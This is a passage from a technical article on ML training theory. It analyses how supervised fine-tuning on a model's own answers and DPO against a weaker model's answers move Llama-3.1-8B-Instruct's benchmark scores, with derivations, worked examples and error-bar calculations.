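The result that $\theta$ keeps its direction assumes that the inputs vary equally in all directions. If they have a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ instead, the same calculation gives an update along $\Sigma\theta$. With two inputs whose variances are 4 and 1, a model at (1, 1) moves along (4, 1), so it increasingly favors the input that varies more. This changes some of its greedy labels, and whether accuracy rises or falls depends on where $\theta^*$ lies. A finite sample also turns $\theta$ somewhat, because the parts of the updates perpendicular to $\theta$ don't cancel exactly. So even this simple model keeps its accuracy only under ideal conditions, and a language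 model is much further from meeting them.

### Information that decoding leaves unused

A model computes its answers from the prompt, its parameters and some random numbers, so they contain no information about which answers are right beyond what the prompt and parameters already hold. This follows from the data-processing inequality in information theory, which states that processing data cannot increase the information it holds about something else. Taken alone, the inequality seems to rule out improvement without feedback.

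But the inequality doesn't account for the computation needed to extract the information. The product of two large primes fully determines the primes, yet finding them can be very hard. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that language models have a similar property. A model can easily compute the probability of any given answer, but finding its most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method does it efficiently in general. If more probable answers also tend to be better, the model holds useful information that ordinary decoding misses.

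Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding is guaranteed to find the most probable answer only if that answer has a probability above ½. Below that, it can fail. On the question about 91, for example, the greedy "Yes" text has a probability of 0.275 and the correct "No" text 0.405. A developer who sampled ten answers and kept the most probable one would get the "No" text 99.4% of the time. SFT on that text would raise its probability, and once it passed ½, greedy decoding would return it. SFT on the model's own output would then have corrected its greedy answer without outside feedback.

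Huang and colleagues call this process sharpening. In their SFT version, the model writes $N$ answers to each prompt, a score that depends only on the model picks one, and SFT trains on the winner. Their theory mostly uses the log-probability of the whole answer as the score. The cost depends on how often the best answer turns up, which they summarise in a coverage coefficient

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

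where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model and $y^*(x)$ is its most probable answer. On the question about 91, this is about 2.5. For an answer of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, it would be about 38,000. To get a model that gives the best answer a high probability on all but a share $\epsilon$ of prompts, the number of samples per prompt has to grow roughly as $C_{\text{cov}}/\epsilon$, and the total number of samples as $C_{\text{cov}}/\epsilon^2$. They also prove that no method that draws the same number of samples for every prompt can do much better in the worst case. A variant that adapts the number to each prompt can: its total grows with $1/\epsilon$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$. (They give a looser version for nearly-best answers, which needs far less coverage.)

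A second version uses a variant of DPO to compare two of the model's own answers and train on the difference between their log-probabilities. In the ideal case, this raises the probability of every whole answer to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and rescales. The result resembles lowering the temperature but can have the opposite effect. On the question about 91, a temperature of 0.5 acts on each token separately and raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.55 to 0.60. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers (the case $\beta = 1$) instead gives answers that begin with "No" 52% to 69% of the total probability, depending on how probability is divided among the less likely continuations.

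In logistic regression with two labels, greedy decoding already picks the more probable one, so sharpening can only make the model more confident. Huang and colleagues note that for models of this linear form, sharpening amounts to rescaling the parameter vector, which matches the lengthening derived above. Greedy decoding can miss the best answer only when an answer consists of many tokens and an early choice affects the later ones.

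How much real models gain depends on whether their more probable answers are better. Huang and colleagues tested this with up to 50 samples per prompt at temperature 1, on mathematics, logic and multiple-choice questions. Correct answers tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones in every combination of model and task they examined. Picking the most probable sample always beat picking one at random, but it beat greedy decoding only in some combinations. Most of the benefit came within the first 10 to 20 samples. They then chose four combinations where selection had worked well and trained the models on the selected answers. This SFT beat the original model's greedy accuracy in all four.

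In some combinations, picking from more samples made accuracy worse. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was too weak on the task for its probabilities to be a good guide. With GPT-3.5 on school word problems, the method favoured short answers, which are more probable because fewer token probabilities are multiplied together. These answers left out the working the model needed to solve the problems.

The choice of score can determine whether training moves a model toward the right or the wrong answer. Another common score is agreement with the majority of the model's own final answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning with this reward converges on the answer that held the majority at the start. It therefore helps when the answers the model is confident in tend to be correct, and amplifies errors when they don't. On the question about 91, "Yes"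 has a 55% majority across several texts, but the most probable text has the answer "No". Majority voting would make this model certain of the wrong answer, while choosing the most probable whole text would lead it to the right one, though neither score gives the model new information about 91.

Sharpening is the main reason the data-processing inequality does not rule out gains from SFT on a model's own outputs. The gain comes from storing in the parameters what a compute-intensive search found. Sharpening does little for SFT on greedy answers, though, because the model can already produce them in one pass, without search, before training.

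### What a reward adds

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on answers it samples itself, but it weights each answer's gradient by a reward. If every answer gets the same reward, the average update is zero by the zero-gradient identity. Zhu and colleagues describe SFT as this kind of training with the weight fixed at 1, on answers from a dataset. When those answers are the model's own temperature-1 samples, the average update is therefore also zero.

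GRPO, a widely used method for training reasoning models, explicitly relies on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, as described in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Before the division, rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 become +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, while four rewards of 1 or four rewards of 0 all become zero. A prompt that the model always gets right or always gets wrong therefore contributes no reward gradient.

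A reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail can also work without subtracting an average. Zhao and colleagues show that, after some simplification, the method then reduces to SFT on the model's own answers that pass, which in their case means answers that are correct and short enough. The loss is the same as in naive self-training, so the improvement comes from the filter.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the same point as an equation. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over all of a model's samples, but over the successful samples alone it averages to the gradient of the logarithm of the success rate. On the question about 91, unfiltered samples don't change the logit of "No" on average, but if a checker discards every "Yes", each remaining sample pushes that logit up by 0.55. A correct verdict on an answer that is right about half the time supplies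 nearly one bit of information (the amount in a fair coin toss) from outside the model.

SFT on greedy answers also has an implicit reward, but it is assigned without checking whether the answer is correct. Wu and colleagues rewrite the SFT gradient as reinforcement learning on the model's own samples, where the reward is 1 for an exact match with the target and 0 otherwise, divided by the probability of the answer. With greedy targets, only the greedy answer is rewarded. On the question about 91, the greedy answer is wrong and has a probability of 0.275, so a sample that matches it gets a reward of 1/0.275, or about 3.6. The correct text with the factors gets a reward of 0.

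## Mathematical analysis: what a rejected answer adds

On the training prompts, SFT on a model's own greedy answers can only strengthen what the model already ranks first. A preference pair adds a second answer, usually a worse one. Whether it can correct the model depends on how the mistakes of its source relate to the model's.

### The gradient of a preference pair

Write $u$ for the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, which is $\beta$ times the difference between $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the chosen answer and for the rejected one. The loss on one pair is $-\log \sigma(u)$, and its derivative with respect to $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference model is frozen, so only the two $\pi_\theta$ terms change with the parameters. Training therefore moves the parameters along

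$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

Before the first step, $u = 0$ and $\sigma(0) = \tfrac12$, so the update is $\beta/2$ times the bracket. The first term in the bracket is what SFT on the chosen answer would use. The second term subtracts the same quantity for the rejected answer, so anything the two answers share cancels.

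If the two answers are identical, the DPO gradient is zero, whereas SFT on that answer would still make the model more confident in it. If they differ but start with the same ten tokens, those ten tokens contribute nothing to the DPO gradient. Suppose that at the first token where they differ, the model gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with A chosen and B rejected. SFT on A would push the three logits in proportion to +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. In the DPO bracket, the probabilities cancel, leaving +1, −1 and 0.

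After that token, the two answers have different contexts, so the cancellation is only approximate. If both end with "I hope this helps", the chosen answer's contribution to the update raises the phrase's probability, and the rejected answer's contribution lowers it by a similar amount.

The factor $\sigma(-u)$ shrinks as the model learns to separate the pair. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this factor can cause a language model to degenerate. The factor probably changed little in the experiment by Geng and colleagues, because with $\beta = 5$ and 500-token answers, training would have to widen the gap between the two log-probabilities by 100 nats to lower it from 0.50 to 0.27.

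Now suppose the chosen answers are random samples from the model being trained, $M$, at temperature 1, and the rejected answers are samples from a weaker model $m$. At the first step the gradients of the chosen answers average to zero, because that is true of any model's own samples. The average first update therefore comes entirely from the rejected answers. For a single token $v$, the average push on its logit is

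$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\big(M_v - m_v\big)$$

which raises the tokens that $M$ favours more than $m$ does and lowers the others. The chosen answers start to matter on average from the second step. By then the model has moved away from $M$, and they pull it back.

### What DPO aims at

For sampled pairs, it is possible to work out where this training would end. Take any two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt. A pair with $a$ chosen and $b$ rejected comes up with probability $M(a)\,m(b)$, and the opposite pair with probability $M(b)\,m(a)$. Among all pairs made of these two answers, the share with $a$ chosen is

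$$\frac{M(a)\,m(b)}{M(a)\,m(b) + M(b)\,m(a)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{M(a)}{m(a)} - \log\frac{M(b)}{m(b)}\right)$$

The DPO loss is lowest when the model's own estimate of this share, $\sigma(u)$, is correct for every two answers. That happens when $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $\log(M/m)$ plus a constant. The reference model here is $M$ itself, so the target is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; M(y \mid x)\left(\frac{M(y \mid x)}{m(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

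Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, derive an equivalent formula by starting with a given target and asking which distribution of rejected answers would lead DPO to it. They tested it on small artificial distributions, using the formula to draw the rejected answers. DPO converged to the target and came closer to it than four other preference losses did. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) likewise shows that the reference model and the distribution of the pairs are enough to determine DPO's optimum.

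When answers are labelled by who wrote them, the win rates between answers fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, which is why the optimum has a formula. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies the broader case, where labels follow an arbitrary table of win rates, and finds that DPO still has a unique optimum but in general no formula for it.

Here is an example with three possible answers and $\beta = 1$:

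| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model $M$ | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Weaker model $m$ | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Ratio $M/m$ | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| $M \cdot (M/m)$ | 0.405 | 0.800 | 0.075 |
| DPO target (rescaled to add up to 1) | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.06 |

The greedy answer changes from A to B. SFT on the greedy answer could not have done this, since it would only have raised A's probability. B overtakes A because $M$ gives B twice the probability that $m$ does, while $m$ gives A a higher probability than $M$ does.

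A larger $\beta$ keeps the target closer to $M$. At $\beta = 5$ the target probabilities are about 0.43, 0.45 and 0.13, so B is slightly more likely than A. When $\beta$ is above about 6.8, A remains the most likely answer. At $\beta = 0.1$ the target gives B more than 99.9%.

The formula doesn't guarantee that B is the right answer. Suppose the question is whether 91 is prime, and $M$ gives the wrong answer "Yes" a probability of 55%. If the weaker model outputs "Yes" 70% of the time, the target at $\beta = 1$ gives "No" a probability of 61%, and the greedy answer becomes correct. But if the weaker model does better on this question and outputs "Yes" only 40% of the time, the target raises "Yes" to 69%. DPO moves $M$ away from answers the weaker model gives more often than $M$ does, which helps only when those answers are wrong.

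Rafailov and colleagues' general result gives another way to see this. They show that if a reward $r$ generates the preferences, the optimal model is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$. The target above has this form with $r = \log(M/m)$, which measures how strongly an answer's text suggests that $M$ wrote it rather than $m$. So the reward is for authorship, and it tracks quality only as far as the two models' answers differ in quality. (Differences in style earn the same reward.)

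A rejected source $m$ can also differ from $M$ while ranking answers the same way. Suppose $m$ is a flatter version of $M$, proportional to $M^s$ with $s$ below 1. The target is then proportional to $M^{1+(1-s)/\beta}$, which sharpens $M$'s probabilities but leaves their ranking unchanged. If $m$ is instead sharper than $M$, DPO flattens $M$. Won and colleagues' artificial test used rescaled distributions of this kind, so it confirms the formula but doesn't test whether DPO can correct mistakes. If smaller models tend to have flatter distributions, part of DPO's effect with a weaker sibling may be ordinary sharpening.

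### The same formula without training

Other researchers had already used this ratio to generate text from two frozen models. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, called the larger model the expert and the smaller one the amateur, and searched for text that maximises

$$\log p_{\text{expert}}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{amateur}}(y \mid x)$$

They reasoned that the failures of large models, such as repetition and drifting off topic, are even more common in small ones. Subtracting the small model's log-probability therefore penalises those failures most. In one of their examples, OPT-13B (a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta) gave substantial probability to repeating "Hawaii" and "Honolulu" where the text needed a year. The correct continuation, "1961", had a probability of only 0.1, but subtracting the log-probability from the 125-million-parameter OPT model moved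 it to first place.

The plain difference of log-probabilities can favor implausible tokens and undervalue obvious ones. In one example, the expert gave the token "NetMessage", which made no sense in the text, a probability of 3 in a billion. The amateur gave it far less, so it outscored every sensible token. In another, both models gave the second half of the word "unicorn" a probability of about 99%, so the right token scored near zero. Li and colleagues fixed both problems by considering only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the expert's top token. In their human evaluation, readers preferred contrastive decoding to nucleus sampling (top-p) for coherence 2.6 times as often as the reverse.

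O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, kept the expert's own probability in the score. Leaving aside the cut-off for improbable tokens, their version gives each token a probability proportional to

$$p_{\text{expert}} \left(\frac{p_{\text{expert}}}{p_{\text{amateur}}}\right)^{\beta_{\text{CD}}}$$

This is the DPO target with $\beta_{\text{CD}} = 1/\beta$, applied one token at a time. The two are not quite equal over a whole answer, because decoding rescales the probabilities at every token, while the DPO target rescales them once over complete answers. Contrastive decoding needs both models every time it generates text, whereas DPO would store the effect of the comparison in one model's parameters.

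With LLaMA-65B as the expert and a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur, O'Brien and Lewis measured these scores on GSM8K:

| $\beta_{\text{CD}}$ | Equivalent DPO $\beta$ | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary greedy decoding) | infinite | 51.0 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 57.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 56.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 44.6 |

Comparing with a much weaker model can therefore correct many greedy answers without any training, but giving the comparison too much weight makes the answers worse overall. The models tested were older and not instruction-tuned, so the size of the gain may differ for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

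The gains also depended on the task. Scores fell by about two points on two tests of factual recall and did not improve on MATH. O'Brien and Lewis suspect that the method amplifies skills the expert has learned better than the amateur, and so can't help with problems far beyond the expert's ability. In 100 GSM8K answers they checked by hand, contrastive decoding led to more arithmetic errors (8 versus 4) but slightly fewer missing steps and misunderstandings.

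The size of the amateur also mattered. The 1.5B amateur helped the 65B expert, but a 7B amateur made it worse on GSM8K. The experiment by Geng and colleagues could have the same problem, because its two models are even closer in size: the 8B model is less than three times as large as the smaller model from the same family.

### Greedy pairs and length normalisation

Geng and colleagues departed from the conditions behind the formula in two ways, so for their experiment it is only a guide.

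The first is that both models wrote greedy answers. In the table with A, B and C, the greedy answer of both models is A, so every pair would have A on both sides and the gradient would be zero. Greedy answers don't show that $m$ gives B only half the probability that $M$ does. Training on other prompts could still change the answer to this one through shared parameters.

When the two greedy answers differ, the same one is chosen every time, so $\sigma(u)$ would have to equal 1 to match the preference data. No finite difference in log-probability makes it equal 1. DPO therefore keeps widening the gap, more and more slowly, until training stops.

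The second is length normalisation. Repeating the derivation with the length-normalised loss gives a target proportional to

$$M(y \mid x)\left(\frac{M(y \mid x)}{m(y \mid x)}\right)^{|y|/\beta} e^{\,c\,|y|/\beta}$$

where $c$ is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a 500-token answer and $\beta = 5$, the exponent on the ratio is 100. A model that reached this target would put nearly all its probability on very few answers. Scores that moved by a point or so after one pass at a low learning rate suggest that the trained model stopped far short of it. The formula is then more useful for the direction of training than for its end point.

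Length normalisation also weakens the cancellation of shared tokens. If the chosen answer has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 500, a first token that both share gets a weight of 1/400 − 1/500, so a fifth of the SFT-like push from the chosen answer remains.

Even with sampled pairs, the formula covers only answers that can appear in the data. In the bold-section experiment, every chosen answer had three headings and every rejected answer had two. Neither source produced answers with 80 headings, so the ratio for such answers is 0/0, which is undefined. The formula therefore cannot explain why the trained model averaged 81 headings. That must come from how the network generalised, and a theory of it needs a model with shared parameters.

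### A theorem about two weak teachers

Geng and colleagues prove such a result for logistic regression. The inputs $x$ are normally distributed as before, and the true labels follow an unknown vector $\theta^*$, here of length 1. A student $\theta_0$ learns from two teachers, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$. For every input, the greedy label from $\theta_c$ is the chosen one and the greedy label from $\theta_r$ is the rejected one.

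$\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the cosines of the angles between these three vectors and $\theta^*$. A higher cosine means higher accuracy. An accuracy of 80% corresponds to a cosine of 0.81 (an angle of 36°), 70% to 0.59, and 60% to 0.31. The only assumption about the teachers is that $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$, so both may be worse than the student.

The student minimises a simplified preference loss, without $\sigma$ or a reference model:

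$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\big(\log p_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big)$$

The update from one pair is $(y_c - y_r)\,x$. The student's own probability cancels, and so does every input on which the teachers agree. Averaged over all inputs, the update is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,v, \qquad v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

This does not depend on the student, so exact training moves the student in a straight line from $\theta_0$ in the direction $v$. The inner product of $v$ with $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive, so $v$ points partly towards $\theta^*$ however bad the two teachers are.

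That doesn't guarantee an improvement, because $v$ also contains the teachers' errors, which may add to the student's. Differentiating the cosine between $\theta_0 + \lambda v$ and $\theta^*$ at $\lambda = 0$ gives the condition that Geng and colleagues call C1:

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle P\tilde\theta_0, P v\rangle > 0$$

Here $\tilde\theta_0$ is $\theta_0$ scaled to length 1, and $P$ removes the part of a vector that lies along $\theta^*$, leaving only its error. The first term is the useful signal from the gap between the teachers. The second term measures how much the teachers' errors align with the student's.

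**Theorem 6.1.** If $\kappa > 0$ and the dimension is large enough, then training with suitable batches, learning rate and number of steps raises the student's cosine with $\theta^*$ by at least an amount proportional to $\kappa^2$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ for any chosen $\delta$.

The first part of the proof assumes exact gradients. The cosine then starts to rise at a rate of $\kappa/\lVert\theta_0\rVert$, and a bound on its second derivative shows how long the student can train before its direction turns away from $\theta^*$. Real training uses random batches, so the second part uses a concentration inequality to show that the student stays close to the path it would follow with exact gradients. The theorem requires early stopping because, without $\sigma$ in the loss, the updates never shrink and the student would eventually point along $v$.

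**Corollary 6.2.** If the two teachers are drawn at random from all vectors with the given cosines $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$, then C1 holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$ once the dimension exceeds a threshold that depends on $\delta$, the gap and the student's accuracy.

This is because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. The teachers' errors are therefore almost perpendicular to the student's, so the second term of $\kappa$ is close to zero and $\kappa$ depends mostly on the first term.

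Geng and colleagues give the example of an 80% accurate student with teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate. In more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs satisfy the condition. Their bound is conservative: a normal approximation suggests that about 65 dimensions would be enough for C1 to hold in 90% of cases.

The theorem shows that two weak teachers can improve a better student, but the gain in this example is very small. If the three models' errors are exactly perpendicular, the best point on the line has an accuracy of 80.2%, only 0.2 points above the student's starting accuracy. If training continues in the direction $v$ indefinitely, the student's accuracy falls to 57%, below that of either teacher.

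The theorem's teachers give greedy labels, so in that respect it fits the language experiment better than the density-ratio formula does. It still differs greatly from a language model because its labels are binary, its inputs vary equally in all directions, and the true rule has the same simple form as the student.

### When the student is also the chosen teacher

In the experiment with the two Llamas, the student wrote the chosen answers itself. Corollary 6.2 does not cover this case because it requires the errors of the model that wrote the chosen answers to be perpendicular to the student's, and here the two models are the same. Theorem 6.1 does cover it, but Geng and colleagues do not work out what its condition requires in this case. The derivation below is new but uses only their equations.

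Set $\theta_c = \theta_0$, so that $\alpha_c = \alpha_0$, and write $\rho$ for the cosine of the angle between the student and the weaker model $\theta_r$. The error part of the student has squared length $1 - \alpha_0^2$, and its inner product with the error part of the weaker model is $\rho - \alpha_0\alpha_r$. Putting these into C1 gives

$$\kappa = (\alpha_0 - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\big[(1 - \alpha_0^2) - (\rho - \alpha_0\alpha_r)\big] = \rho\,\alpha_0 - \alpha_r$$

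Training on the student's own labels over the weaker model's therefore helps at first only if

$$\rho\,\alpha_0 > \alpha_r$$

A student that is better than the weaker model may still fail to improve. Its own labels only make its vector longer, as they do when it trains on them alone, so its greedy labels can change only because it moves away from $\theta_r$. The product $\rho\,\alpha_0$ is the cosine that the weaker model would have with the truth if its accuracy came entirely from its similarity to the student. If $\alpha_r$ is higher than this, the weaker model has learned something true that the student has not, and moving away from it makes the student less accurate.

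If the two models' errors are independent, $\rho = \alpha_0\alpha_r$ and $\kappa = -\alpha_r(1 - \alpha_0^2)$. The value of $\kappa$ is negative for every weaker model that does better than chance, so training hurts. In this case, combining the student with the weaker model would do better than the student alone, so moving the student away from the weaker model makes it worse.

Since $\rho$ determines how often the two models give the same label, the condition translates into a minimum rate of agreement. For a student with 80% accuracy:

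| Accuracy of the weaker model | Agreement needed for a gain | Agreement if errors are unrelated | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62% | 58% | 80% |
| 70% | 76% | 66% | 90% |
| 75% | 84% | 69% | 95% |

If the sibling is 70% accurate, the two models must agree on more than about 76% of inputs. At about 76% agreement, the sibling repeats about 65% of the student's mistakes, compared with about 40% if their errors were unrelated. The closer the sibling's accuracy is to the student's, the more of the student's mistakes it must share.

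Above the threshold, the possible gain grows quickly as agreement rises. If the 80% student and its 70% sibling agree on 80% of inputs, the student can reach at most about 80.4% accuracy along the line. At 85% agreement, it can reach about 83%. At the maximum of 90%, the sibling makes all of the student's mistakes and more. The student then lies between the truth and the sibling in one plane, so it can reach 100% by moving straight away from the sibling. If it moves too far, it overshoots and its accuracy falls toward 75%.

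In this model, the ideal source of rejected answers therefore has the student's own faults in a stronger form. Li and colleagues made the same assumption about small language models, and they always used the smallest model from the expert's family as the amateur. Geng and colleagues also used another model from the same family, and Llamas of similar design may well fail on similar questions. The table also fits O'Brien and Lewis's finding that a 7B amateur did harm where a 1.5B one helped, although that is only one comparison.

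Reversing the preference labels reverses $v$, so to first order exactly one of the two directions helps, unless $\kappa$ is zero. In the experiment, preferring the model's own answers over the weaker model's gave +0.4 points, and the reverse gave −0.7. Taken at face value, those signs are what one would expect if the 3B model shares enough of the 8B model's mistakes. Geng and colleagues don't report how often the two Llamas agree, but this could be measured without any training. Comparing a few models with similar accuracy but different rates of agreement would test the condition well.

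### Where the information comes from

The model's own answers contain no information about what is right beyond what the model already has. The rejected answers can add some, because another network wrote them and they show where that network differs from the model. But they do not show which of the two is better. In their experiment, Geng and colleagues supplied that as a single one-bit judgement about the whole dataset, that the 8B model is better than the 3B model. All 50,000 labels follow from this judgement, so if it is wrong, training runs in the opposite direction.

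The judgement only has to be right on average. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* reports that, among pairs where checking the final answers could tell the two responses apart, the larger model's response was better in 84.5% to 89.1% of pairs on search tasks but only about 66% to 67% on reasoning tasks. In the logistic model, whether wrong labels like these do harm depends on whether the errors point the same way as the student's.

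A model can learn more from preference pairs than which final answers are correct. Lee and colleagues had Nvidia's Nemotron-4B write several solutions to each of 3,500 mathematics problems, then paired the solutions to train the larger Nemotron-8B with DPO. They built four kinds of pair: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right. All four, including wrong over right, raised the average mathematics score from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, and right over wrong raised it most.

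Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. That is plausible for pairs in which both solutions are right or both are wrong. There is less reason to expect a wrong solution to be better reasoned, on average, than a right one by the same model, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with the labels.

Their scores on science and engineering questions fit the idea that the rejected answer contributes more than the chosen one. Averaged over the four kinds of pair, scores were 0.5 points higher when the rejected solution was wrong rather than right, but only about 0.1 points higher when the chosen solution was right rather than wrong. These differences are very small, but they are in the direction we would expect from the average first update.

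The worse answers can come from the same model as the better ones. O'Brien and Lewis found that the expert, given a poor prompt, can serve as the amateur. In the bold-section experiment, one model wrote both answers, and one was worse by the developers' chosen measure because they had asked for two headings instead of three. In both cases, the information came from people who knew how to make the model do worse.

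## Whether the measured drop and gain exceed benchmark noise

Mathematically, both SFT on greedy answers and DPO on preference pairs can raise or lower a benchmark score, so their effects on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct have to be measured. The two measured changes, −1.2 and +0.4 points, are small. Geng and colleagues give no error estimates, but the scores and test set sizes are enough to calculate rough ones.

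### The error in one score

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies the standard formula for this. If a model gets a share $\bar s$ of $n$ independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\bar s\,(1-\bar s)/n}$$

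and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of such questions lies within about two standard errors of the measured one 95% of the time. For GSM8K, with 1,319 questions and a score of 83.7%, the standard error is 1.0 point.

The table applies the formula to the untrained 8B model. The last two columns convert each change after training into a number of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Standard error (points) | SFT on own answers | DPO, own over weaker |
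|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.4 | +56 | +28 |
| BigBench-Hard | 6,511 | 0.6 | −39 | −85 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.7 | −40 | +25 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.0 | −11 | +7 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 1.7 | −14 | +4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 1.5 | −5 | +6 |
| IFEval | 541 | 1.8 | −10 | +10 |
| HumanEval+ | 164 | 3.0 | −6 | +1 |

These are approximations. AlpacaEval 2 and TruthfulQA can give partial credit, in which case the formula overstates the error.

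The standard error of the eight-benchmark average is the square root of the sum of the eight squared standard errors, divided by 8, which comes to 0.55 points. HumanEval+ accounts for almost half of that sum because it has only 164 problems but the same weight in the average as MMLU, which has 14,042 questions.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

If two models had taken separate tests, the error of the difference between their averages would be $\sqrt{0.55^2 + 0.55^2}$, or 0.78 points. But the trained and untrained models answered the same questions. If a test happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall and the difference hardly moves. Miller's formula for this paired comparison is

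$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B\,\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. Calculating $\rho$ requires the results question by question, which Geng and colleagues do not print. They evaluated their models with Ai2's *Open Language Model Evaluation System (OLMES)*, which records predictions for each question, so they could probably have calculated it without running anything again.

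Without those records, the best guide is a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the paired error of a difference is about as large as the error of one model's score. That corresponds to $\rho = 0.5$ and gives a paired error of 0.55 points here.

The error of the average depends on how many questions exactly one of the two models gets right. Wang's rule implies about 180 such questions on GSM8K, but two versions of the same model should agree more often than a typical pair. If SFT changed whether the answer was correct on only a quarter as many questions, and the same held on the other benchmarks, the error would halve from about 0.55 to 0.28 points. The true value is probably between the two, but that is a guess.

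The next table shows each change divided by each possible error, using the unrounded DPO gain of 0.45. A ratio of about 2 is the usual threshold for statistical significance.

| Assumption | Error (points) | SFT vs untrained (−1.2) | DPO vs untrained (+0.45) | DPO vs SFT (+1.65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate questions | 0.78 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Same questions, Wang's rule | 0.55 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
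| Same questions, a quarter as many changed verdicts | 0.28 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 6.0 |

The DPO gain is below the threshold even in the most favourable row. The SFT drop exceeds the threshold once the comparison is paired, and the difference between the two methods exceeds it in every row.

An experiment of this size also had little chance of detecting a real gain of 0.45 points. Miller shows that a test with a 5% false-positive rate detects a true difference at least 80% of the time only if the difference is at least about 2.8 standard errors. With a standard error of 0.55 points, that is about 1.5 points. To detect a gain of 0.45 points as reliably, every benchmark would need about twelve times as many questions.

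### Which benchmarks the drop and gain come from

HumanEval+, IFEval and TruthfulQA account for three-quarters of the SFT drop but have only 1,522 questions between them, about 5% of the total. The 3.6-point fall on HumanEval+ equals six programming problems. None of the eight SFT changes exceeds 1.2 times its benchmark's standard error, so the evidence for a drop depends on the small losses adding up.

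Half of the DPO gain comes from IFEval, where it amounts to about ten prompts. Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. The entire net DPO gain comes from the four benchmarks here with fewer than 1,000, while scores on the four larger ones fell by 0.1 points in total.

The most statistically significant change in the DPO run is a drop of 1.3 points on BigBench-Hard, or 2.4 standard errors. None of the seven gains is much above one standard error. The formula may overstate the significance of the drop, though, because BigBench-Hard consists of 23 kinds of task, and a model tends to get questions of the same kind right or wrong together. If DPO changed how the model formats its answers to one kind, the model could lose points on dozens of questions at once. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many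 questions about each passage.

The result also depends on giving every benchmark equal weight. When every question counts equally instead, the SFT model got about 69 fewer right out of 29,199 (−0.24 percentage points), and the DPO model about 4 fewer (−0.01). MMLU makes up nearly half of these questions, which biases the count toward it. Without MMLU, the SFT model got about 125 fewer right out of 15,157 (−0.8 points), and the DPO model about 32 fewer (−0.2). So part of the SFT drop remains when questions are weighted equally, but the DPO gain disappears with or without MMLU.

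Equal weights are reasonable for anyone who cares as much about following instructions as about exam knowledge. With those weights, "DPO improved the model" means that the model got slightly better at some skills and worse at others, and its average score rose.

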